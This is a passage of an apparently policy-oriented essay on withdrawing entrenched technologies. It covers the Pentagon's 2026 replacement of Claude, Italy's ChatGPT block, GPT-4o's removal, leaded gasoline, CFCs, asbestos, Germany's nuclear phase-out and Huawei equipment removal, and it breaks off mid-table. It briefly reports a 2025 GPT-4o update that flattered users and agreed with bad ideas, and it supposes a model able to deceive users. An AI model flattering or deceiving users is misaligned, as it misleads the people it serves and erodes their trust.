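The migration started slowly. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing Claude in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Air Force did not issue its own order until May 21. The deadline moved from August 27 to September 2 and then to September 29.

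Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (Jung Seung-pil, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The report came more than five weeks after the original August target but less than a week after the final deadline. Sources told the BBC that the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran (Wu, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

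The process took a little over seven months, well below Saunders's estimate, likely because much of the surrounding software could stay in place while the models changed and because competitors were ready. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the order against Anthropic, and the Pentagon also brought in Elon Musk's company xAI. The migration suggests that early forecasts can overestimate how long it takes to leave a supplier, at least when the customer is powerful and in a hurry.

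How well the new models work is less clear. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he had led the dispute with Anthropic and had reason to call the move a success. Another official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The change of model only partly explains that difference, because the official was using the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which did not let users build agents. Neither account includes measurements of the work before and after the change.

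The government also stayed interested in Anthropic's newer technology. According to news reports cited in the California court's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, started deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, while the rest of the department was supposed to be removing the company's products. A government that withdrew a model over a safety flaw might likewise be tempted to adopt a more capable one from the same company.

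### Why a safety withdrawal could be harder

Pentagon staff had no particular reason to fear Claude. Three days before the order, Hegseth told Anthropic that it had "exquisite capabilities". If users believed a model was dangerous, many would probably be more willing to give it up, but a dangerous flaw would also make a seven-month phase-out much harder to justify. Throughout this phase-out, the military kept using a product in wartime that it had officially called an unacceptable risk.

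If the hypothetical benefits office could safely keep its AI agents running for seven months, it could hire and train caseworkers before switching the agents off, and avoid the queue of 100,000 applications that an immediate stop would cause. The Pentagon's experience is therefore a useful guide when officials can tolerate a flaw for a few months, perhaps with extra checks, but much less useful when the flaw requires an immediate stop.

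The Pentagon also had more power to compel people than most governments have over the public, because it employs the users and its contractors depend on its money. It still met resistance. South Korea could end its free service by order, but its residents could open another chatbot on their phones. Leaving was also easier for the Pentagon because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and the company had no technical means of shutting down models already running on the Pentagon's systems. The department could therefore leave on its own schedule, which an agency could not do if its supplier abruptly turned off a faulty model.

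Other AI models took over Claude's work, which matters most for the claim about AI dependence. Any flaw that Claude shared with OpenAI's and xAI's models would still be in the Pentagon's systems. The only sign that anyone went back to working without AI is one official's remark in March that some staff were searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. The official didn't say how much slower this was.

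Michael has since promised that the Pentagon will "never again" rely on one AI supplier, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Using more than one should make the next change of supplier easier, but it could also make a return to work without AI less likely, because officials who always have another model available have less reason to keep people who can do the analysis themselves.

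### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Because the block was sudden and applied only to Italy, economists could compare Italians with people in neighboring countries.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before ChatGPT was blocked in Italy and the four after. Less experienced Italian programmers became about 10 percent more likely to record some output on the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work also rose. The effect then shrank. Experienced programmers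 produced about as much as before, but did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs.

Novices did better without ChatGPT, possibly because they had been losing more time to its bad answers than they gained from its good ones. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an analysis of 517 programming questions in which ChatGPT got 52 percent wrong and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. Current models write far better code, so removing them would probably have a different effect.

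An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that output fell by about 50 percent for two working days. That figure covered only releases, meaning finished versions of a program, by programmers who listed an employer or other organization. Only about 2.4 percent of these programmers made a release on a given day. Broader measures of their output showed no clear fall. The 2024 paper replaced the 2023 version.

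While ChatGPT was blocked, many Italians could still use Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Some also got around the block. The earlier version of the paper found a rise in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and in the use of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. The 2024 paper calls its evidence on this tentative. If many programmers kept using ChatGPT despite the block, the study understates the effect of losing it.

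ChatGPT had also been public for only four months, so few organizations would have dismissed staff or rebuilt their software around it. The episode shows that people can lose a new and unreliable chatbot without much disruption, and that a government achieves little by blocking one product when similar ones remain available.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

People can resist losing a model even when they lose no skill, data or money. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained that the new model felt cold, and some described the old one as a friend or partner they had lost. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again, and OpenAI soon restored it.

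The economic switching cost was close to zero. Users kept their accounts, saved conversations and subscriptions, and OpenAI considered the new model better. But users missed GPT-4o's manner, and a measure of dependence based on skills or contracts would not have captured that attachment.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Six months of overlap with newer models had given most users time to switch, and OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent still chose GPT-4o on a given day. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

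OpenAI did not present either removal as a response to danger, so in August 2025 it had little reason to refuse paying customers who wanted the model back. It might have resisted the same protests if it had found a serious flaw. But users' emotional attachment would make some flaws harder to deal with. For example, a model that flatters people may do the most harm to those most attached to it, who are also the most likely to demand it back.

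In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and agree with bad ideas. The company restored the previous version within days. This was the easiest kind of rollback, because the previous version was recent and nobody had had time to build much on the new one.

### Outages

Outages take AI away without warning and at times users don't choose, so researchers can compare what people do during an outage with what they do just before and after it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) did this in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* and found stock trading fell while ChatGPT was down. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, which suggests some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret it.

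This is good evidence that people use AI for a task, but weak evidence that they can't do the task without it. An investor who expects ChatGPT to return within hours can wait. Caseworkers would probably do the same, and their office would have no reason to call back retired staff or restart its old software. An outage of several weeks would be much better evidence, though people could still use another company's model.

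### The kind of withdrawal that remains untested

| Case | What people used instead | Kind of withdrawal | Time taken or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at civilian agencies, 2026 | Mostly other companies' models, where they needed a replacement | Supplier switch | Removed in days, available again after about five weeks |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Other companies' models, and Excel for a few tasks | Supplier switch | Just over seven months |
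| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Other AI tools, ways around the block, or no AI | Partly a supplier switch, partly a return to work without AI | About four weeks |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The previous version | Version rollback | A few days |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-5, then GPT-4o again for subscribers | Forced upgrade, followed by a partial version rollback | Reversal announced in a day |
| ChatGPT outages | Other AI tools, no AI, or waiting | Brief and partial return to work without AI | Usually hours |

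None of these cases involved an organization that had relied on AI for years and then planned to do the same work with people and ordinary software. The clearest example of people going back to working without AI is still the small Norwegian colonoscopy trial.

The Pentagon could have run a larger test during its phase-out by having a few teams of analysts work for a week without any AI model and comparing their speed and accuracy with those of teams using Claude and its replacements. The work could have used old intelligence reports, so that no operation depended on the result. The test would have given the department an estimate of what it would lose if a flaw turned up in all its models at once, which it cannot get just from having several suppliers.

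## Withdrawing harmful products: leaded gasoline, CFCs and asbestos

When the United States first limited lead in gasoline on health grounds, in 1973, drivers had been buying leaded fuel for fifty years. No organization has relied on AI agents for anywhere near that long. Leaded gasoline, CFCs (a family of refrigerants and propellants) and asbestos can therefore show how governments withdraw a product after an economy has come to depend on it, which the removals of AI cannot.

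### Leaded gasoline: the warnings of the 1920s

In 1922 Thomas Midgley and other researchers at General Motors discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead prevents "knock", the premature burning of fuel in an engine. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. It let carmakers build more powerful engines, and refiners liked it because it was a cheap way to raise octane, a fuel's resistance to knock (Newell and Rogers, 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*). Cars designed for high-octane fuel ran badly on lower-octane fuel, and some engines needed a little lead to protect their valves.

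Scientists warned of the danger of leaded gasoline before it was first sold. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz report that the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. One of the service's directors opposed an investigation, arguing that it might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. This is Gans's case for learning by use, but it failed here because hardly anyone independent was looking for harm. General Motors paid for the main government study, and by 1924 the contract gave the company selling the additive a veto over what the researchers published.

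In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died and 35 others suffered severe poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded gasoline, and production stopped for more than nine months in 1925. The industry resisted a permanent ban. Midgley insisted that only lead could raise the power of fuel, a claim the historian Bill Kovarik calls false.

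Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded fuel would be in "nearly universal use" before the government noticed, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. The Surgeon General appointed seven experts to assess the hazard. In January 1926 they reported that they saw no good grounds for a ban, but they warned that wider use might create dangers they had been unable to observe and asked for further research (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*). Sales resumed, and for the next four decades most of that research came from scientists paid by the industry.

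### Leaded gasoline: new cars, limits and credits

The withdrawal of leaded gasoline began with catalytic converters, which were meant to reduce other pollutants in car exhaust. Lead ruins them, so nearly all new American cars needed unleaded fuel from the 1975 model year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made gas stations sell it and required these cars to have a fuel inlet that only an unleaded nozzle would fit. Owners of older cars could keep buying leaded gasoline.

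Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted EPA's first health-based limits on lead in gasoline, recall in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that the agency issued them in December 1973. Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, sued. It won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court in Washington ruled five to four that EPA could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm. Further changes delayed the limits until October 1979.

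| From | Limit for large refiners, grams of lead per gallon |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8, averaged over all gasoline |
| October 1980 | 0.5, averaged over all gasoline |
| Late 1982 | 1.1, in leaded gasoline only |
| 1985 | 0.5, in leaded gasoline only |
| 1986 | 0.1, in leaded gasoline only |
| 1996 | Ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles |

The early limits let a refiner comply by selling more unleaded gasoline, without taking lead out of its leaded gasoline. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits. Additive makers argued that lead was disappearing anyway, and small refiners complained that they could not meet the deadlines. But refiners that had already invested in unleaded fuel did not want their competitors to escape the expense, according to *Leading the Charge*, a study of the program's politics. New evidence of harm to children also made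 relaxing the limits harder to defend, and EPA tightened them instead.

To make the limits on lead in gasoline affordable, EPA let refiners trade lead credits. Suppose, using invented volumes, that one refinery makes 10 million gallons of leaded gasoline with 0.8 grams of lead per gallon when the limit is 1.1. It can sell its unused 3 million grams to a small refinery that makes the same amount with 1.4 grams per gallon, so that together they meet the limit. At the early price of less than a cent per gram, the small refinery would pay under $30,000. From 1985, refiners could also save unused credits for later, stricter years, and they saved 10.6 billion grams.

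Small refiners persuaded a court to strike down one interim lead limit because EPA had little evidence that the untested market in lead credits would develop in time (Environmental Law Reporter, *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA*, 1983). The market did develop, and by mid-1987 refiners were trading more than half of the lead they used. Newell and Rogers estimate that trading and saving credits cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. The scheme also attracted about 600 "alcohol blenders", mostly large service stations that diluted leaded gasoline with alcohol and sold the resulting credits. Their reports were full of errors, and some sellers of invalid credits may have disappeared before EPA caught them.

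EPA expected the 0.1-gram limit to cost refiners $608 million in 1986. It valued the benefits to children's health, engines, fuel economy and air quality at about $1.9 billion that year. It valued the additional benefit of lower blood pressure in adults at more than $5 billion. By 1988 lead use in gasoline had fallen to less than 1 percent of its peak, according to EPA's 1996 notice in the Federal Register. Newell and Rogers attribute 36 percent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988 to the limits on refiners, which kept more than half a million tons of lead out of the air. Most of the rest came from people replacing their old cars.

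The United States took about 22 years to withdraw leaded gasoline after setting its first health-based limits. The EPA waited until 1996 to avoid damaging older engines, although its own figures supported a complete ban in 1988. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began its campaign against leaded gasoline, 117 countries still used it. Algeria was the last to stop selling it for cars, in July 2021. UNEP estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year (DW, *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol*, 2021).

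Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and lead from car exhaust remains in city soil. Additives such as MTBE replaced about a third of the octane lost in the final phase of removing lead from gasoline, but MTBE leaked into groundwater, and many states later banned it.

### CFCs: from a hypothesis to a treaty

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs, or chlorofluorocarbons, as refrigerants in 1928. At the time, refrigerators used gases such as sulfur dioxide and ammonia, which could poison people if they leaked. CFCs were nonflammable and far less toxic. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam, air conditioners and cleaning fluids for electronics. By 1974 the world was producing about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types.

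In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs are stable enough to reach that height intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them. As ozone is lost, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

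Nobody had yet measured an ozone loss they could attribute to CFCs. Producers called the hypothesis unproven, though DuPont, the largest, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans anyway. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Manufacturers switched to pump sprays or to hydrocarbon propellants, which were cheaper. World production of the two main CFCs fell by about a quarter, but growth in other uses had brought it back to nearly its 1974 level by 1987.

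British Antarctic Survey scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in 1985 that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. In September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs. They signed it two weeks before research flights over Antarctica yielded the first published decisive evidence that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. Governments then repeatedly tightened the treaty's schedule.

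| Agreement | Schedule for CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, cut by half from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

Poorer countries got about ten extra years before each limit applied, but China and India initially stayed out. They argued that richer countries had caused the problem and should pay for the more expensive replacements. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers the additional cost of changing over, such as the new equipment a refrigerator factory needs to work without CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By the early 2020s the fund had approved roughly $4 billion in spending. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers.

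### DuPont's change of position

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, lobbied against further US limits in the early 1980s but supported international limits in 1986. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, turned down a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. Less than three weeks later, DuPont announced that it would phase them out.

In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that DuPont was largely following its commercial interests. CFCs were a cheap commodity with modest profits. Substitutes would cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont was better placed than most of its rivals to develop these substitutes.

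Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to the science and to the threat of regulation. DuPont had largely abandoned its research on substitutes around 1980 and had no finished product in 1986. The timing of its final decision in 1988 supports Parson's account. On March 15, between Heckert's refusal and the announcement, a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was also declining over heavily populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. But the prospect of selling substitutes probably made it much easier for DuPont to accept that evidence, and the Montreal Protocol had already guaranteed a market for them.

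### Exemptions, results and leftovers

Richer countries ended most production of new CFCs by 1996, nine years after the treaty and 22 after the hypothesis. Poorer countries had until 2010. The treaty let members request exemptions for uses that were essential for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no acceptable alternative. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine. The United States ended sales of CFC inhalers containing albuterol, the most common asthma drug, after 2008 and sales of the last remaining types after 2013.

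Some patients paid more after this change because the new inhalers were under patent and cheap generic versions of the old ones disappeared. Anupam Jena and colleagues (2015), in JAMA Internal Medicine, found that privately insured patients' average cost per albuterol prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban, and that use fell slightly.

The ozone layer has begun to recover. *Emergence of Healing in the Antarctic Ozone Layer* (Solomon et al., 2016) found that the September ozone hole had shrunk by more than 4 million square kilometers since 2000. The UN-backed *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and one of the main types lasts about a century.

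Some producers also broke the rules. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in Nature that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although official production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the findings became public. Old refrigerators and building foam still leak CFCs. Many of the replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

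### Asbestos: the ban that failed in court

Asbestos is a mineral whose fibers resist fire and most chemicals. Builders and manufacturers used it in insulation, cement pipes, roofing and brakes. US consumption peaked at about 803,000 tonnes in 1973, according to the US Geological Survey. British government investigators had already reported in 1930 that about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers they examined had scarred lungs. Researchers established a link to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, in 1960.

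Companies hid what they knew about the dangers of asbestos. In 1935 the president of one American manufacturer wrote that the less said about asbestos, the better. Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that an insulation worker's successful lawsuit in 1973 began the modern era of asbestos litigation. Lawsuits, workplace limits and substitutes then reduced US consumption by more than 90 percent by the early 1990s, while bans contributed very little.

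EPA started work on a general asbestos ban in 1979 and issued it in 1989. The ban would have ended nearly all uses in three stages by 1997. EPA estimated that it would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or very roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. Manufacturers and other opponents sued, and in October 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

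The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. But the Toxic Substances Control Act, the law behind the ban, required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection. EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing more, without working out how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules could save, and at what cost. The judges held that EPA should have started with the mildest option and moved to a stricter one only after showing that the milder ones would not give adequate protection.

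The judges also faulted EPA for neglecting the dangers of substitutes. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the ban's expected benefit, and the judges found EPA's case strongest there. Most new cars already had asbestos-free disc brakes. But older cars had brake systems designed for asbestos, and a study EPA had commissioned raised doubts about how safely they would stop with other linings, so a ban might have caused crashes as well as preventing cancers.

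Finally, the judges examined the cost of each product ban separately and found large differences that the average had hidden. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each, and banning shingles would cost $72 million to $106 million per life. These figures understated the bans' value because EPA had counted only lives saved before 2000, and asbestos diseases often take decades to appear. EPA argued that the later, uncounted lives justified the expense. The judges replied that the agency could not choose such a short period and then rely on benefits it had not calculated.

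The bans on new uses of asbestos and on five minor products, such as flooring felt, survived. Rothschild (2024) writes that the defeat led many to consider the law ineffective, and that EPA stopped trying to use it to ban chemicals. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. The European Union, under different rules, decided in 1999 to ban nearly all uses of asbestos by 2005.

### The 2024 asbestos rule

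By the time EPA tried again to ban asbestos, US use of the raw fiber had fallen to less than 0.1 percent of its peak, according to *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024). The only type still imported was chrysotile, or white asbestos, and the only known users of the raw fiber were eight chlorine plants, between 42 and 83 years old. They used it in diaphragms, which separate chlorine from the other products. These plants made up about a third of the industry's US capacity.

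Converting all eight would cost $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion. But EPA expected the companies to convert over the coming decades anyway, and newer equipment uses less electricity, so it estimated the rule's net effect on the industry at between a saving of $1 million and a cost of $43 million a year, depending on how it weighed future costs. The cancer prevention it could quantify was worth only $3,000 to $6,000 a year because so few workers were still exposed, though cleaner air from lower electricity use could be worth millions. A ban with those figures would probably have failed the 1991 test.

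The rule ended imports of asbestos for diaphragms in May 2024 but gave the plants five, eight or twelve years to stop using it, according to AIHA's *Asbestos Part 1 Chrysotile Regulation Summary*. Six of the eight plants must stop within five years (EHS Today). The last diaphragms could therefore remain in use until 2036, 47 years after the first ban. The rule banned most asbestos brakes and vehicle parts after only six months.

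In 2025 the Trump administration told the court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped the plan that July (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025). Industry groups argued in court that the ban was too strict, while a union and public health groups argued that it was too weak. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all their challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), because none of them had properly shown that the rule harmed its members.

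The rule is therefore in force as EPA wrote it, but the judges did not decide whether it was lawful. Two months earlier, other judges on the same court had struck down EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, under the same law (Bergeson, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride Rule*, 2026). The court might have struck down the asbestos rule too if a chemical company with a clear stake, such as Olin, which withdrew in May, had stayed in the case.

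Neither ban required anyone to remove asbestos from buildings. In late 2024 the EPA concluded that the asbestos already in buildings also poses an unreasonable risk, but it has not yet issued rules for it under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A separate 1986 law requires schools to inspect for asbestos and manage what they find, which often means leaving undamaged material in place because careless removal releases fibers. The law covers more than 30,000 schools, according to a 1988 ruling published by Justia.

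People also keep falling ill long after they are exposed to asbestos. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 2,479 deaths from mesothelioma in the United States in 1999 and 2,597 in 2015, more than forty years after asbestos use peaked.

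## Withdrawing infrastructure: nuclear power, Huawei equipment and the Horizon system

Infrastructure is harder to withdraw than leaded gasoline, which drivers gave up by using a different pump at the same station. A power grid, a phone network or a payment system has to keep working while its owner replaces it. A government that relied on AI agents to process benefit claims would likewise have to keep processing claims while it replaced them.

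### How a submarine reactor became the standard

Most nuclear power plants use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Heavy-water reactors use water made with a heavier form of hydrogen, and gas-graphite reactors use gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons. The economist Robin Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light water came to dominate because the US Navy gave it a head start, even though many experts thought other designs were better.

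The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines, so it paid to develop the light-water reactor and launched its first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, in 1954. When the US government then wanted a civilian power plant quickly, partly for Cold War prestige, light water was the design that engineers knew best. The plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957, used a reactor adapted from one planned for an aircraft carrier. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, whereas the main rival designs could run on natural uranium. The United States removed this advantage by selling enriched uranium cheaply to its allies. France gave up its own gas-graphite design for light water in 1969.

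The manufacturers also subsidized nuclear power. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse lost heavily by selling utilities complete "turnkey" plants at a fixed price. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), many utilities underestimated what nuclear plants cost because of these low prices, and went on to order more without a fixed price. Utilities had ordered most of the plants running in 2017 before reliable figures on construction and operating costs were available.

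A subsidy can therefore help buyers learn a technology's value, but it can also mislead them. The Kenyan bed-net vouchers showed the full retail price, while utilities that bought turnkey plants could not see the manufacturers' losses. A ministry that pays one dollar for AI agents could make the same mistake as the utilities if it plans its future staffing around that price.

The history fits Arthur's model well, because early purchases added to experience with light-water reactors and made them more attractive to later buyers. It is less clear that the world ended up with a worse reactor, because nobody knows how good the rivals would have become with as much money and practice. Britain stayed with gas-cooled reactors and had long delays and high costs. Canada built a successful heavy-water program, which shows that a country could avoid the dominant design if it was willing to pay for its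 own.

Cowan's case concerns the choice between reactors, which resembles the choice between AI suppliers. Germany has given up nuclear power altogether, which is closer to going back to working without AI.

### Germany's phase-out

In June 2000 Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with utilities to phase out nuclear power. Each reactor could produce a fixed amount of electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years, before closing. Owners could earn back most of their investment, and the country had two decades to find other sources of power.

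Angela Merkel's government changed course in late 2010 and extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down within days. By the summer, parliament had closed eight of the country's 17 reactors for good and set closing dates for the other nine, with the last due to close at the end of 2022. When Russia cut gas supplies after invading Ukraine, the government let the final three run until April 15, 2023.

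Germany relied heavily on nuclear power, which had supplied about 22 percent of its electricity in 2010. It could close eight reactors at once because other power plants could run more. Closing the rest took 12 years, and a shortage of natural gas delayed the final closures.

Germany's two reversals on nuclear power led the government to agree in 2021 to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 2016 that they deserved compensation for some of their losses, including certain investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. The owners also have to dismantle the reactors, which takes many years and typically costs hundreds of millions of euros or more for each one. The phase-out mainly brought this expense forward, since they would have had to dismantle the reactors eventually.

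### The cost of replacing nuclear power

Replacing the electricity from Germany's closed nuclear reactors probably cost society much more than closing them did. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data on power plants to estimate which ones would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and net imports made up most of the lost output. Their draft put the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The draft estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year, as quoted in *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

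The version that Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022 gives a much lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, though pollution deaths still account for most of the cost. Even at the low end, one year's cost exceeds the whole compensation settlement.

Researchers estimate these deaths from the extra pollution and studies of how pollution affects death rates, since nobody can identify the people who died because a particular reactor closed. They then put a monetary value on each death. The draft's figures imply at least $7.6 million per death, and halving that value would cut the $12 billion total by about a third.

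The estimate also depends on what Germany would have done otherwise. Supporters of the phase-out argue that it helped build political support for wind and solar power, which might have grown more slowly if the reactors had stayed open. Germany's coal-fired generation fell by roughly half between 2010 and 2023. Coal use could have fallen faster with the reactors running, so the decline doesn't refute the estimate, but it does make the long-run effect much harder to measure than the effect in any one hour.

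The phase-out did reduce the risk of a nuclear accident, but Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate that risk, or the damage from an accident, to think the benefits exceeded the costs. A rough calculation supports them. If a major accident would cost €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government has estimated for Fukushima, the phase-out would have to prevent one at least every 67 years to justify the low estimate of its cost, or every 25 years to justify the high one. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years with two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten or so reactors that Germany closed by 2017 would have had one about every 700 years. Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, but the true rate would have to be about ten times higher to change the conclusion.

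Germany's experience is therefore evidence that entrenched technologies can be withdrawn, but it also shows that withdrawing one for safety can cause more harm than it prevents. Closing the coal plants first would have reduced that harm. If the benefits office gave up its AI agents over a flaw that wrongly rejected one claim in 10,000, the resulting queue could easily harm applicants more than the flaw had.

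### How Huawei reached rural America

Small phone companies in the rural United States bought equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap. These phone companies serve few customers over large areas, so the price of each radio tower matters a lot. In 2004 the state-owned China Development Bank agreed to lend up to $10 billion to Huawei's overseas customers, and it later raised the limit to $30 billion. It is uncertain how much the lending affected prices in rural America, and Huawei has long denied that it owes its success to government support.

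The United States was also paying for some of the equipment. Rural carriers receive federal subsidies for serving places where phone service is unprofitable, and they could spend that money on Huawei products until the end of June 2020. A congressional committee had already warned American companies in 2012 not to buy from Huawei or ZTE.

US officials worried that Chinese law could oblige the companies to help China's intelligence services, and that manufacturers can often access their equipment remotely for maintenance. The US government never published proof that Huawei had used a rural network to spy, and both companies have denied that their products are a security risk, as The Verge noted. Officials acted because of what the equipment would make possible. A government might have to decide on similar evidence whether to withdraw an AI model that seems capable of deceiving its users but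 has done no known damage.

### Paying carriers to remove it

A US law of March 2020 required the removal of Huawei equipment and created a program, usually called "rip and replace", to reimburse smaller carriers. The first estimate of the cost was $1.8 billion, but by 2022 carriers had asked for $5.6 billion, according to The Verge's *The cost of ripping and replacing Chinese cellular equipment has ballooned*. Requests rose partly because Congress opened the program to larger companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the program, accepted $4.98 billion of the requests as reasonable, but Congress had provided $1.9 billion.

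With less than 40 percent of the money, most carriers could not finish, and by January 2024 only five had fully replaced their equipment. The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, wrote to Congress that almost 40 percent of the participants could not finish without more funding and that some might have to close, which could leave some areas without service (reported by The Verge). For nearly five years after the law, the government left in place equipment that it considered a threat to national security, largely because it had not paid to replace it.

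Congress authorized the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024. In spring 2025 the FCC gave nearly all the carriers the rest of their money and one year to finish. Carriers had completed 13 of the 126 projects by December 2025 and 53 by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Lack of money was clearly a large part of the problem, though the May 2026 deadline probably also hurried carriers.

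Many companies still missed the deadline. In March, the FCC turned down two requests for more time because the companies had not shown that the delays were beyond their control. It granted extensions to 26 companies in May (Broadband Breakfast) and to four more in June (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*).

The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) lists what was holding carriers up:

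| Problem | Share of carriers, December 2025 report | Share of carriers, June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Getting replacement equipment | 17% | 35% |
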